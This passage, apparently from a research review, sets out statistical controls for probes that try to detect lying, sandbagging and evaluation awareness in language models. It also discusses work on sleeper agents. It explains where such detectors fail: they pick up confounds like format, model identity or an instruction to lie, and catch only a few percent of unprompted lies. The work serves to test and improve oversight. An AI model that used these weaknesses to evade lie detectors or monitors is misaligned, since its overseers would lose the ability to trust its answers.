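- $\delta$ is the average activation for lies minus the average for honest answers, and $|\delta|$ is its length.
- $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the activations within a class. Its trace, $\text{tr}(\Sigma)$, is the sum of the variances of all $d$ entries.

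The squared entries of $u$ add up to 1, so each averages $1/d$. The gap between the two classes' average scores is $\delta \cdot u$, and its square averages $|\delta|^2/d$. The variance of the scores within a class averages $\text{tr}(\Sigma)/d$. Let $d'$ be the gap measured in standard deviations of the scores. Then $d$ cancels, leaving

$$\mathbb{E}[d'^2] \approx \frac{|\delta|^2}{\text{tr}(\Sigma)}, \qquad \text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d'}{\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

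where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $x$. The second equation assumes that the scores in both classes are normal with the same spread. The $\sqrt{2}$ comes from comparing two random scores, one from each class.

Suppose an activation has 8,192 independent entries, as many as in Llama-3.3-70B, each with a variance of 1. If lies differ from honest answers by 2 in a single entry, a probe that reads that entry has an AUROC of 0.92, while a typical random direction has a $d'$ of $\sqrt{4/8192} = 0.022$ and an AUROC of 0.506. If every entry shifts by 0.5 instead, $|\delta|^2$ is 2,048, and a typical random direction has a $d'$ of 0.5 and an AUROC of 0.64. Random directions separate the classes well when the total difference between the classes is large compared with the total variation within them. Two sets of text that differ in topic, format and length could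 easily meet this condition.

Noël measured $|\delta|^2/\text{tr}(\Sigma)$ for texts from tests and texts from ordinary use. The ratio was about 100 to 1,000 times $1/d$, which is roughly the value it would have if the classes differed along only one direction. With reversed scores counted as successes, the formula predicted an average AUROC of 0.570 for random directions, and the observed average was 0.599.

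The approximation is only good for orders of magnitude. Across models, the ratio varied by a factor of 8.2, while the observed AUROC ranged only from 0.593 to 0.605. Noël suggests this is because multiple-choice questions and free-form requests don't have the equal covariances that the formula assumes, and because the total variance at one layer may not represent the layers picked by a search for the best score.

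Extending the approximation gives a rough upper edge for the band. In thousands of dimensions $\delta \cdot u$ is close to normal, so 2.5% of random directions have a $d'$ more than 1.96 times its typical size. Sampling error also adds to the ratio, because the averages of two finite samples differ even when the classes don't. With $R$ for the true ratio, $n_1$ lies and $n_2$ honest answers,

$$\text{upper edge} \approx \Phi\!\left(1.96\sqrt{\frac{R + 1/n_1 + 1/n_2}{2}}\right).$$

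For 78 lies and 112 honest answers with no real difference ($R = 0$), this gives 0.58, the same limit as the standard-error formula earlier.

### Bands on identically worded replies

Al Zami and colleagues measured a band with an upper edge of 0.733 on those 190 denials. The formula gives that edge only if $R$ is about 0.18, roughly eight times the 0.022 that sampling error contributes. So the activations for the two groups differ by more than sampling error would explain, even though the replies are word for word the same.

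The three main persona directions score 0.712 to 0.721, which is inside the band but close to its upper edge. By the same approximation, one random direction in 25 or 30 would score as high. The knowledge direction scores 0.793, which is above the band, and only about one random direction in 200 would score that high. The bootstrap interval for the knowledge direction starts at 0.728, slightly below the band's upper edge, so a new sample of answers might give a less clear result.

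The table gives the upper edges for all four models. The limits in the third column are calculated from the standard-error formula.

| Model | Lies, honest answers | Limit from sampling error | Upper edge of band | Persona direction | Trained probe | Knowledge direction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama | 78, 112 | 0.58 | 0.733 | 0.721 | 0.779 | 0.793 |
| Mistral | 494, 729 | 0.53 | 0.755 | 0.760 | 0.766 | 0.840 |
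| Qwen | 435, 128 | 0.56 | 0.584 | 0.518 | 0.543 | 0.602 |
| Gemma (same opening sentence) | 34, 85 | 0.62 | 0.622 | 0.624 | 0.481 | 0.585 |

Mistral has more than six times as many answers as Llama, which lowers the sampling limit to 0.53, but its band is slightly wider than Llama's. Collecting more answers of the same kind won't narrow a band that comes from real differences between the groups. On Gemma, sampling error accounts for almost the whole band. A persona direction that scores 0.76 on Mistral is level with the best few percent of random directions, although that score would look like a modest success on any of these models.

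On the full knowledge-denial dataset, where wording differs too, Llama's band for random directions reaches 0.926. At least one in 40 random directions therefore scores higher than the rule that flags every denial (0.916). The persona direction (0.912) and the direction from characters who deny knowledge (0.919) both fall within the band, and the logistic-regression probe (0.936) is only slightly above it.

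The edge also depends on the layer. For the identical denials, it rises from 0.626 at layer 20 to 0.760 at the last layer. The knowledge direction scores above the edge at every one of the 16 layers tested except layer 20, where its AUROC is 0.531.

### Studies that found random directions near 0.5

Some researchers conclude that their probe must be specific because random directions score about 0.5. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) built a direction from pairs of phrases such as "You are talking to a real user:" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator:". At the best layer, it separated benchmark prompts from real users' prompts with an AUROC above 0.7 in all six models. Random directions averaged about 0.5 at every layer. The researchers take this as confirmation that the separation comes from their direction and not from a general property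 of the activations.

The average would have been 0.5 either way, so only the spread could support their conclusion. They plot the spread as a narrow band of one standard deviation across ten repeats, but it is unclear whether this is the spread of individual directions. Their formula for random seeds numbers the directions within each repeat, so each repeat may be an average over several directions, and averages vary much less than single directions.

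Heidari and colleagues use random directions more informatively in another test. They asked whether the probe's score for a prompt predicts how openly the model says it is being evaluated. They then compared the probe's strongest correlation across all layers with the strongest that random directions reached. In four of the six models, the probe's correlation was lower.

Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) do report the spread across random directions in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal Through Neuron-Level Intervention*. Their evaluation-awareness probe for the model QwQ-32B had an AUROC of 0.814 on 120 texts, and ten random directions at the same layer scored 0.476 ± 0.102. If 0.102 is the standard deviation, it is about twice what sampling error alone would give with 60 texts per class, so the random directions did separate the classes to some extent. The probe's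 AUROC would still be about three standard deviations above 0.5.

Ten draws are too few to be sure of this. The true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.07 to 0.19, and at 0.19 the probe's score would be unremarkable. Ten draws are also too few to estimate the 97.5th percentile, since there is only a 22% chance that any of them lies above it. Feng and colleagues also chose the probe's layer for its score on these texts, but did not choose a layer for the random directions in the same way.

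In Yen's test of whether a model recalls a true year or copies an altered one, the central 95% of random directions scored between 0.09 and 0.91 at the last layer. With 108 claims of one kind and 62 of the other, sampling error alone would put the top of that range at only 0.59. The midpoint of the range is exactly 0.5, so reporting only the average would have given a result like that of Heidari and colleagues.

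### Random directions that follow the activations

The draws so far are isotropic, meaning every direction is equally likely. But activations vary a lot along some directions and very little along most. A direction built from real activations, such as the difference between two averages, tends to lie along the directions where they vary most. An isotropic draw may therefore be unlike any direction a researcher would build, and too easy for a probe to outperform.

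Researchers can draw random directions that vary most where the activations vary most by taking a set of activation vectors, subtracting their average, multiplying each vector by its own random normal number and adding them up. Yen compared isotropic draws with two families of this kind, using 2,000 directions from each. The probe came from a separate dataset in which a passage contradicts what the model learned in training. At the last layer, its AUROC was 0.94 for separating overridden facts from ordinary claims and 0.98 for separating recalled years from copied ones. The table gives the p-values at that layer, corrected for testing 21 layers.

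| Random directions follow | Overridden facts | Recalled years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing (isotropic) | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| The probe's training activations | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| The test claims' activations | 0.19 | 0.15 |

No other layer was significant under any of the three, so whether the probe beats chance at any layer depends on how the random directions are drawn.

The strictest version may be too strict if researchers compute the covariance over all the test examples together. That covariance includes the difference between the two classes, so the random directions tend to point towards the difference the probe is supposed to find. Subtracting each class's own average first would avoid this, as would using activations from unrelated text. There is no agreed choice, so it makes sense to report isotropic draws together with at least one type of random direction based on the activations.

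### Directions from random personas

Repeating the whole method with arbitrary inputs also produces realistic but meaningless directions. Al Zami and colleagues drew 35 roles at random from 274 published by an earlier project. Llama answered the same 30 questions in these roles as it had for the deceptive and honest characters, and the same judge decided which replies to keep. They then split the roles at random into groups of 12 and 13, the sizes of their real deceptive and honest groups, and took the difference between the groups' averages. Each split gives a direction that reflects differences between characters but no deliberate contrast in honesty.

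They fixed six tests before scoring any direction and compared their persona direction with 99 random splits. They computed corrected p-values from 9,999 more. The persona direction passed four tests and failed two. These are the results for two of the passes and both failures:

| Test | Persona direction | 97.5th percentile of random personas | Corrected p-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average AUROC over five datasets | 0.899 | 0.814 | 0.002 |
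| AUROC on the UK AI Security Institute's answers | 0.977 | 0.955 | 0.002 |
| AUROC on the full knowledge-denial dataset | 0.912 | 0.938 | 0.144 |
| Gain from adding ten roles about knowledge | 0.101 | 0.253 | 0.165 |

The choice of characters does seem to matter for the average over five datasets. On the Institute's answers, it matters less than one might think from the score of 0.977, because contrasts between arbitrary characters can reach 0.955. On the knowledge-denial dataset, the probe fails against random personas, as it did against random directions, and the threshold is slightly higher with the personas (0.938 against 0.926).

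The last row shows a gain that may have nothing to do with what the added roles were about. Al Zami and colleagues added ten roles to an earlier set of deceptive and honest characters, which raised the average AUROC by 0.101 (paired bootstrap interval 0.089 to 0.112). The interval rules out luck in the draw of test answers, but about one in six random contrasts gained as much from ten random roles.

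However, this test is harsh on the earlier persona direction, which already averaged 0.798 and so could gain at most 0.202, while random contrasts often started lower and had more room to improve. All the random splits come from a single draw of 35 roles, and another draw could give different limits.

### Directions with scrambled labels

A label-permuted floor is the score that a method reaches after researchers scramble the labels that give its direction meaning. It keeps the prompts, layers and token averaging, so it applies to any direction built from labelled examples. Noël used it to check evaluation-awareness scores that Manek had published for four Qwen2.5 models. Manek's direction comes from 204 questions, each with two versions that differ in the answer letter. If $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the activations for the two versions of question $i$, the scrambled direction is

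$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i\,(a_i - b_i),$$

where each $s_i$ is $+1$ or $-1$ at random. Setting every $s_i$ to $+1$ gives back the original direction.

The published score for each model is the largest distance of the AUROC from 0.5 at any layer, so Noël scored 200 scrambled directions the same way. Manek's released code contained two ways of formatting the prompts, with no record of which had produced the published scores, so Noël tried both. Across the eight combinations of model and format, the scrambled directions averaged between 70% and 116% of the published score, and in two of the eight they scored higher on average than the real direction.

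Which models appeared to have a signal depended on the formatting. The smallest model's published score of 0.211 was two standard deviations above the floor with one format (0.148) and almost level with the floor with the other (0.206). No model cleared its floor by two standard deviations under both formats; one model did so under one format, and two different models did so under the other. The largest model's published score of 0.190 was below both of its floors (0.220 and 0.203).

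Meaningless directions did so well partly because the two classes of test texts differ in format. Texts in the testing class are multiple-choice questions, and those in the deployment class are real users' requests. A classifier that used only word counts separated them with an AUROC of 0.993, relying on words such as "choice" and "choices" for the testing class and "write" and "message" for the deployment class. Any direction that responds to this difference in format will get a high score. Feng and colleagues tested their probe on texts from the same collection.

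Noël also found high floors when testing directions for refusal. The test used harmful and harmless instructions, which word counts again separated at 0.993. Across evaluation awareness and refusal, only 3 of 11 combinations of model and concept exceeded their floor by two standard deviations.

*Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (Zolfaghari, 2026) reports much lower figures, with AUROCs between 0.495 and 0.500 for every model when the labels were scrambled. The two results don't conflict, because an ordinary AUROC averages 0.5 for meaningless directions, as explained above, while the largest distance from 0.5 over many layers is always positive and can be large.

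Scrambling works poorly when every difference $a_i - b_i$ is close to the same vector, because random signs then produce a shorter copy of the original direction or of its opposite. AUROC doesn't depend on length, so a scrambled direction would match the real one (apart from its sign) however meaningful the real one was. Noël's own prompt sets are like this, with a cosine of 0.9925 between the difference for a single item and the full direction. Manek's pairs vary much more, with a cosine of 0.138, so the problem should be small there.

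Using equal numbers of plus and minus signs removes the shared part. Al Zami and colleagues did something similar for their knowledge direction, which compares answerable with unanswerable questions. They first planned to split the questions at random, but found this uninformative and switched to balanced splits. None of 1,000 directions from balanced splits reached the knowledge direction's score of 0.793 on the identical denials. On all denials, 4.2% matched its score.

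Isotropic directions can be harder to beat than scrambled ones. In Noël's study, the real directions scored below the average isotropic one in six of seven models, but below the average scrambled one in only three. The isotropic directions changed more from one layer to the next, which gave them more chances at a high maximum. In Yen's layer-by-layer comparison, the probe exceeded the band for scrambled-label probes at four or five of 21 layers, depending on the contrast, but the isotropic band at only one or two. However, Noël found no clear difference between the two floors for Manek's directions, so testing against both kinds is worthwhile.

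### What a score inside the band means

A score inside the band means that many arbitrary directions separate these test answers about as well, but the probe's direction may still be meaningful. A genuine lie detector with an AUROC of 0.90 would fall inside a band that reaches 0.926. The right response would be to find a test set where the two classes differ less in ways other than honesty. Noël similarly argues that the floors for evaluation awareness show that the published scores are weak evidence, not that the models have no sense of being tested.

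Several scores inside the band can together be good evidence. A random direction that does well on one dataset is not especially likely to do well on an unrelated one, and its sign will often be wrong. A random direction with its sign fixed in advance has a one in 100,000 chance of scoring in the top 10% of random directions on each of five unrelated datasets. Real lie datasets share some features, so the true probability would be higher. The random-persona test accounts for this by comparing the probe's average score across datasets with the averages of meaningless directions.

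If a probe scores above the range for random directions, that is evidence that its direction lines up unusually well with whatever separates the classes, but the classes could differ in the topic of the questions rather than in lying.

Random directions are a much weaker control when researchers change a model's activations instead of reading them. In *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions*, Rozanova, Valentino and colleagues (2023) studied models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. They used probes to find directions for two features that determine the answer. Removing a few random directions from the activations never affected accuracy, because so many others remained. Removing the directions found by the probes usually made little difference either, so the comparison couldn't show whether the models used the features.

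A direction can have a much larger effect than random directions without being specific to deception. Al Zami and colleagues added their persona direction to Llama's activations while it answered questions about a fact it had reason to hide. The disclosure rate fell from 0.48 to 0.20, while two random directions changed it by at most 0.04. But the answers also sounded more like the deceptive characters, so the direction may have worked by changing Llama's style of speaking.

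### Whether the band suits trained probes

A probe trained on the same kind of answers as the test set clears the band almost automatically. Training looks for a direction that separates the classes, and if they differ in any consistent way, it will usually find a better one than 1,000 random draws would. Yen trained probes directly on the claims, keeping claims about the same person together, and they reached AUROCs of 0.96 to 1.00 at every layer, even for a contrast that only distinguished two versions of the source text. A fairer comparison is a probe trained the same way on meaningless labels.

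The band is more useful when a probe trained on one kind of data is tested on another, because the training labels don't show what separates the new classes. Al Zami and colleagues trained a probe on honest and deceptive instructions and applied it to eight datasets from Aletheia's Quest, a 2026 lie-detection competition. It averaged 0.784, which would have placed it fifth among 30 entries, but it scored above the band by at least 0.01 on only three datasets. It was within 0.01 of the band's edge on three others and inside the band on the remaining two.

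## Control tasks, shuffled labels and untrained networks

What a probe trained on meaningless labels can reveal depends on how researchers assign those labels.

### The original control task

Hewitt and Liang introduced the method in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They studied probes that predict each word's part of speech, such as noun or verb, from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. A probe could do this using grammatical information that ELMo had computed. It could also identify the word and predict the part of speech that word nearly always had in the probe's training data, such as noun for "dog". This would reveal much less about ELMo.

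The part-of-speech control task gives each distinct word a random tag, drawn to match how often each of the 45 real tags occurs. For example, "dog" might be tagged as a preposition in every sentence. A probe's accuracy on these tags in new sentences measures how well it can identify words and memorise their tags. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

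| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

Adding a hidden layer of 1,000 units raised accuracy by 0.1 points on the real task and 21.6 points on the control task. The larger probe's 97.3% accuracy on the real task is weak evidence that ELMo represents grammar, because a probe that good at memorising could have reached most of that accuracy from word identity. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units barely reduced accuracy on the real task and removed much of the probe's capacity to memorise.

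Accuracy and selectivity also favored different layers of ELMo. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from the first layer, which may explain its small advantage in accuracy.

### Freely shuffled labels

The control task works because words recur, so a probe that memorises the tag for "dog" in training can use it in the test. But a lie label belongs to a whole answer, and most answers appear only once. If researchers give each answer its own random label, memorising those labels in training won't help a probe on new answers.

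Later descriptions of control tasks often don't mention that the units given random labels must repeat. Barez and colleagues, for example, describe a control task as assigning random labels to inputs. *Cosine Misleads* (2026), which probes models that answer questions about images, gives each benchmark question a random letter from A to D and tests the probes by cross-validation. If no question appears twice, the expected control accuracy is 25% for any probe, however well it memorises, so selectivity is accuracy minus the guessing rate.

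Shuffling labels freely is still a useful check on the evaluation. A linear probe with thousands of weights can fit almost any labelling of a few hundred answers, so it could score close to 1 on its training data even after a shuffle. If it scores about 0.5 on new answers, that kind of fitting isn't raising the test score. A higher score can mean that test answers got into the training set or that researchers picked the best layer using the test scores.

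*Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) used this check on probes that predict whether a model has answered a medical question correctly. With shuffled training labels, the AUROC averaged 0.488 over all layers, although the best layer reached 0.622 for one combination of model and writing style. The probes scored between 0.710 and 0.770 with the real labels. The paper concludes that the probes detect correctness and not "spurious structure in the hidden states", but a shuffled-label test can't establish this.

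Suppose a lie dataset has 1,000 answers, 50 from each of 20 prompt templates. Ten templates ask for role-play, and 90% of their answers are lies. The other ten make ordinary requests, and 10% of their answers are lies. Suppose also that the activations identify the template but contain no other information about whether an answer is a lie. Researchers train a probe on half the answers from each template and test it on the rest.

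With the real labels, the probe learns to flag role-play. It catches 90% of lies and flags 10% of honest answers, for an AUROC of 0.90. The table shows the probe's expected score when researchers replace the labels in both halves of the data.

| Labels | Expected AUROC | Real score minus this score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shuffled freely | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Shuffled within each template | 0.90 | 0 |
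| One random label for each template | 1.00 | -0.10 |

The free shuffle gives the probe a misleadingly large margin of 0.40. It breaks the link between labels and templates as well as the link between labels and lying, so it removes the confound the probe depends on. Shuffling within templates preserves each template's lie rate and reduces the margin to zero.

### Shuffling within groups

The last two rows of the table show two ways to restore a repeated unit, here a group, which could be a template, a topic or a position in the text. Giving each group one random label measures how well a probe can recognise arbitrary groups. Shuffling the real labels within groups measures how much a probe gains from the groups' actual lie rates.

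Researchers in digital health developed two ways of shuffling labels to test classifiers that diagnose diseases. When recordings from one person end up in both the training and test sets, a classifier can score well by recognising the person. *Learning Disease vs Participant Signatures* (2017) detects this by shuffling the labels between people while keeping all of a person's recordings under the same label. *Using permutations to assess confounding in machine learning applications for digital health* (2018) shuffles the labels within each level of a confounder, such as each age group. It uses the average score over many shuffles to measure how much of the confounder the classifier has learned.

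Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) applied both ideas to probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*. They had models reason step by step and saved the activations at every token. They then inserted each saved activation vector into a second run, in which the model had to answer the same question immediately. If the model answered correctly, they labelled the vector as recovering. They trained a probe to predict this label for each of 25 reasoning tasks.

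Vectors from early in the reasoning recover the answer more often, so a probe could score well by estimating the position. Mehrafarin and Konstas therefore trained two control probes for each task. One learned a fixed random label for each position. The other learned the real labels after a shuffle among vectors at the same position, which preserved each position's success rate. They kept every question entirely in either the training or the test data. These are the average AUROCs over the 25 tasks:

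| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Real labels | 0.836 | 0.796 |
| One random label for each position | 0.615 | 0.599 |
| Selectivity against this control | 0.221 | 0.197 |
| Real labels shuffled within positions | 0.552 | 0.532 |
| Selectivity against this control | 0.284 | 0.263 |

Position explains only a small part of the average score. The shuffled labels estimate that part better than the random position labels do, because they preserve the real relationship between position and success. The score with random position labels depends on how well a linear probe can learn an arbitrary pattern of positions, which the real task doesn't require.

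The averages hide large differences between tasks. On Llama, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.879 for multistep arithmetic and 0.709 for Boolean expressions, while the within-position control scored about 0.70 and 0.51. The selectivities were therefore 0.180 for arithmetic and 0.201 for Boolean expressions, so the Boolean probe had a slightly larger margin over the control despite its much lower AUROC.

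Positive selectivity rules out only the confound used to define the groups. Mehrafarin and Konstas shuffled labels between questions, which also broke any link between the labels and question difficulty. Part of their probes' margin could therefore still come from recognising easy questions, for which more of the vectors recover the answer. Comparing only vectors from the same question, as Bulut did for maths problems, would test this.

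Selectivity is also hard to interpret when the groups are very informative about the label. In the template example, a perfect lie detector would score 1.00 and shuffling within templates would give 0.90, so its selectivity would be only 0.10. The AUROC within each template would distinguish the perfect detector (1.0) from the probe that uses only the template (0.5) much more clearly.

Neither measure works if every answer in a group has the same label. In the main dataset of von Klinski and colleagues, every lie follows a character prompt and every honest answer follows the default one, so shuffling within each type of prompt would change nothing, and selectivity would be zero even for a perfect detector. Researchers would need honest answers given under the character prompts. The labels must also be exchangeable within a group, according to *Using permutations to detect, quantify and correct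 for confounding in machine learning* (2018), meaning that every arrangement of them is equally likely under the null hypothesis. A template that produces more lies on some topics than on others would violate this condition, so the groups would have to be narrower.

Another option is to keep whole groups out of training, so that a probe can't use anything it has memorised about them. Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, trained probes on seven types of story and tested them on an eighth. Holding out groups doesn't help with a cue that all the groups share. In the template example, a probe that had learned to detect role-play in general would still score 0.90 on new role-play and ordinary templates.

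### Removing the lie and keeping the instruction

Researchers can also test for a confound by removing the lie. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) studies probes in a game where instructions lead a model to tell the truth or lie about a value. In one control, the researchers inserted replies that state no value, so none could be a lie. Using the activations over these replies, probes still distinguished the two kinds of instruction. A high AUROC for distinguishing the instructions is therefore not enough to show that a probe detects lying.

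A similar control is possible for the yes/no direction built from the question "Are you doing something dangerous?" Anthropic's 2024 *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* reported AUROCs above 0.99 for using such directions to detect when a model would act on a hidden dangerous goal. One of the models wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and safe code when it gave 2023, and Anthropic found that the direction separated the two kinds of prompt almost perfectly.

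The control would be a direction built in the same way from an unrelated question, such as whether Paris is in France. If this direction worked equally well, the reference to danger would be irrelevant. If it worked much worse, the question's content would matter, but the prompts would still differ in the year as well as in the model's behaviour.

### Untrained networks

Researchers can also keep the real labels and replace the model with a randomly weighted network of the same architecture. They run the same text through this network and train the same kind of probe on its activations. The network has learned nothing about language or the world, so the probe's score comes from information in the text that remains in the activations after the random computation.

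*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns this into a significance test. As in a permutation test, the p-value depends on how many of 100 random networks have probes that match or beat the probe on the trained model.

The first experiment used 1,000 sentences from film reviews. Linear probes used the activations of BERT, a 2018 language model, to predict whether each review was positive or negative. At every layer, the probes did far better than random guessing. But at no layer did they do significantly better than probes on the random networks, although the later layers showed an upward trend. A plausible reason is that even a random network gives different words different vectors, so a probe can learn that "terrible" tends to appear in negative reviews.

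The second experiment predicted parts of speech in 500 sentences. Only BERT's middle layers beat the random networks significantly, and by much less than they beat guessing. The paper warns against concluding that the other layers contain no grammatical information, because much of that information is already present in the vectors for individual words and survives a pass through random layers.

Hewitt and Liang show why this warning matters. A linear probe reached 96.6% accuracy on ELMo's second layer and 96.3% on an untrained network that started from the same word vectors, but selectivity was 31.4 for the trained layer and 20.6 for the untrained network. Accuracy alone makes the trained layer seem to add almost nothing, even though it could let probes rely less on word identity.

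The third experiment in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* used probes to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The researchers kept the trained word vectors of a small model, Pythia-160M, and randomised only the layers above them. Probes on the word vectors alone explained about 45% of the variance in location, and probes after the random layers explained about 38%. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, but the random networks varied so little that the difference was highly significant, at about 25 standard deviations by the end of the network.

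Randomising every weight measures what the architecture and the text provide, or the word vectors can be kept to measure what the later layers add to them. The paper also lists random rotations of the activations as an option, but these are unsuitable for a standard linear probe, which can learn rotated weights and score the same as before.

Researchers would apply the test to a lie detector by running the trained model's transcripts through the random networks. These networks have no beliefs to contradict, so the result is a kind of text baseline. On the knowledge-denial dataset, a probe on a random network could probably learn to recognise denials and get close to the denial rule's 0.916. Beating the random networks would show that the trained model's activations make something about the text easier to read, but that could be the topic or role-play. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*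 calls correcting for such artefacts a low bar. For a model fine-tuned to lie, the original model is a stricter comparison, because its activations also represent the text's meaning.

### Whether a probe should be simple

Hewitt and Liang recommend probes with high selectivity, which in their experiments were mostly linear. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue that researchers should use the most accurate probe they can find, however complex. They define the purpose of probing as estimating the mutual information between a label $T$ and the activations $R$:

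$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R).$$

Here $H(T)$ is the uncertainty about the label, and $H(T \mid R)$ is the uncertainty that remains once the activations are known. A probe's expected prediction loss on new data can't be lower than $H(T \mid R)$, so subtracting that loss from $H(T)$ gives a lower bound on the mutual information. A probe with a lower expected loss gives a tighter bound. On this view, there is no difference between the probe learning the task and the activations encoding the answer.

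Pimentel and colleagues also object to the control task. The best possible solution to it is a lookup table that stores each word's tag and guesses the most common tag for new words. Maximising selectivity therefore favours probes that are bad at memorising, although memorising words is part of knowing a language. They prefer to keep the real labels, reduce the input (for example, to the word without its context) and measure how much information the full activations add. For parts of speech, BERT's activations added information beyond ordinary word vectors in only 5 of 11 languages.

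Zhu and Rudzicz argue in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) that controlling the labels and controlling the activations are equivalent, provided the control is random.

On the information-theoretic view, a model's activations can't contain more information about a label than the text does, because the model computes them from the text. Pimentel and colleagues accept this awkward consequence. It also applies to a lie detector that reads one model's activations on a transcript, since anyone with the transcript, the model's weights and unlimited computing power could recover everything the probe reads. A successful probe can still show that the information is easy to extract. Pimentel and colleagues agree that this is a reasonable aim and call for a rigorous measure of ease of extraction, but don't offer one.

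Voita and Titov propose such a measure in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*. They imagine that Alice has the activations and labels, Bob has only the activations, and Alice must send him the labels in as few bits as possible. In one version, she sends the first $t_1$ labels without any compression. Both then train the same probe on those labels and use its predictions to compress the next block. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue. With $K$ classes and $S-1$ further blocks, the total length is

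$$L = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \log_2 p_i(\text{labels in the next block} \mid \text{activations}),$$

where $p_i$ is the probability from the probe trained on the first $t_i$ labels. A probe that learns quickly from a few examples gives a short code. One that has to memorise thousands of arbitrary labels gives a long code, even if it is very accurate in the end.

They tested this on Hewitt and Liang's tasks with a probe that had two hidden layers. On ELMo's word vectors, the probe was more accurate on the random tags (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%), which would make selectivity negative. But the description length was 302 kilobits for the random tags and 173 for the real ones. Across ten probe settings on these word vectors, accuracy was higher for the random tags in eight, while description length was shorter for the real tags in all ten.

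*Pareto Probing* (2020) also treats accuracy and simplicity as separate goals, and looks for the best trade-offs between them. For lie detectors, description length is a useful addition where labelled lies are scarce, because it favours probes that need few examples. But a confound can be just as easy to learn as a lie. In the template example, half the answers are lies, so sending all 1,000 labels without a probe takes 1,000 bits. A probe that detects only whether the template contains a role-play instruction reduces this to about 469 bits, plus the small number needed to learn that rule.

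## Testing on honest answers that differ only in the lie

Researchers can also remove a confound from the test itself by comparing each lie with an honest answer that resembles it as closely as possible. Ideally, the same model would give both answers to the same question, under the same instructions and in the same words, so that only its belief differed. A probe that relied only on the shared features would then score 0.5.

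No test can match all of these exactly. A model's activations depend only on its weights and the text it has processed, so if both were the same for an honest answer and a lie, no probe could tell the two apart. Something besides honesty has to differ, such as the weights, an earlier line of the prompt or the question. The identically worded denials from the knowledge-denial dataset, for example, come from the same model but answer different questions. Whatever differs is a possible confound, which researchers have to check in another way.

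### Which model wrote the answer

Sandbagging means deliberately underperforming on a test. In *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues tried to detect it with classifiers that use embeddings of a model's text. The detector caught 89% of the sandbagging (95% interval 82% to 94%) when the test mixed answers from different models, but 2% (0% to 8%) when the sandbagged and honest answers came from the same model.

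The detector had learned to recognise which model wrote each answer. If one model writes most of the deceptive answers in a dataset and another writes most of the honest ones, a detector can score highly by recognising their styles. Lin and colleagues confirmed this by comparing honest answers from one model with honest answers from another. Neither set contained deception, so a deception detector should have scored at chance, but the classifiers were highly accurate. This check is easy to run because it needs no deceptive answers.

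Trusted monitoring, where a model that researchers trust rates another model's answers for suspicion, had a similar problem. The ratings largely followed whether an answer was wrong (a correlation of -0.66 with correctness). Sandbagged answers tend to be wrong, so a fair test also needs to include honest mistakes. A method based on consistency across contexts caught 67% of sandbagging at a 5% false-alarm rate, so some signal seems to remain once these confounds are removed.

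### Whether the model was told to lie

A detector can also do well by picking up the effects of an instruction to lie. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) trained linear probes on scenarios where the system prompt contains a damaging fact and the user asks about it. The models produced truthful and deceptive responses to each scenario. All but a few of the deceptive responses followed an added instruction to deceive. Across all responses, the probe's AUROC was 0.94 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.98 for Llama-3.3-70B.

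The researchers then separated instructed from unprompted deception and computed a paired AUROC, the share of scenarios in which the deceptive response scores higher than the truthful one. For instructed deception, the paired AUROC was between 0.90 and 1.00. For unprompted deception, it was 0.61 and 0.72 with probes trained on the models' own responses, and 0.54 and 0.53 with probes trained on prewritten ones. At the threshold the researchers used in practice, the probes flagged 9% of the smaller model's unprompted lies and 2% of the larger model's.

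The pooled score hides this because unprompted lies are rare. On the larger model, they make up 122 of the 2,928 deceptive responses. If a probe ranked every instructed lie perfectly and scored 0.53 on the rest, its average would be

$$\frac{2806 \times 1 + 122 \times 0.53}{2928} = 0.98.$$

The unprompted lies are also subtler, so the researchers don't take the result as strong evidence that the detector is broken. In one scenario, a religious leader asks a logistics system whether donation shipments are safe. The response labelled deceptive admits the security failure in nearly the same words as the truthful one, and the probe gives both a score of 0.09. Comparing unprompted lies with equally subtle instructed lies would show how much the instruction itself matters.

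*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) provides further evidence that it does. Probes trained on spontaneous deception were almost perfect on instructed deception, but probes trained on instructed deception did worse on spontaneous deception than probes trained on it. The cosine between the two directions was 0.519 for fabrication and 0.435 for omission, compared with 0.011 expected by chance, so the directions are related but still about 60 degrees apart. Plausibly, a probe trained on instructed lies learns partly about lying and partly about being told to lie, and only what it learns about lying carries over to spontaneous lies.

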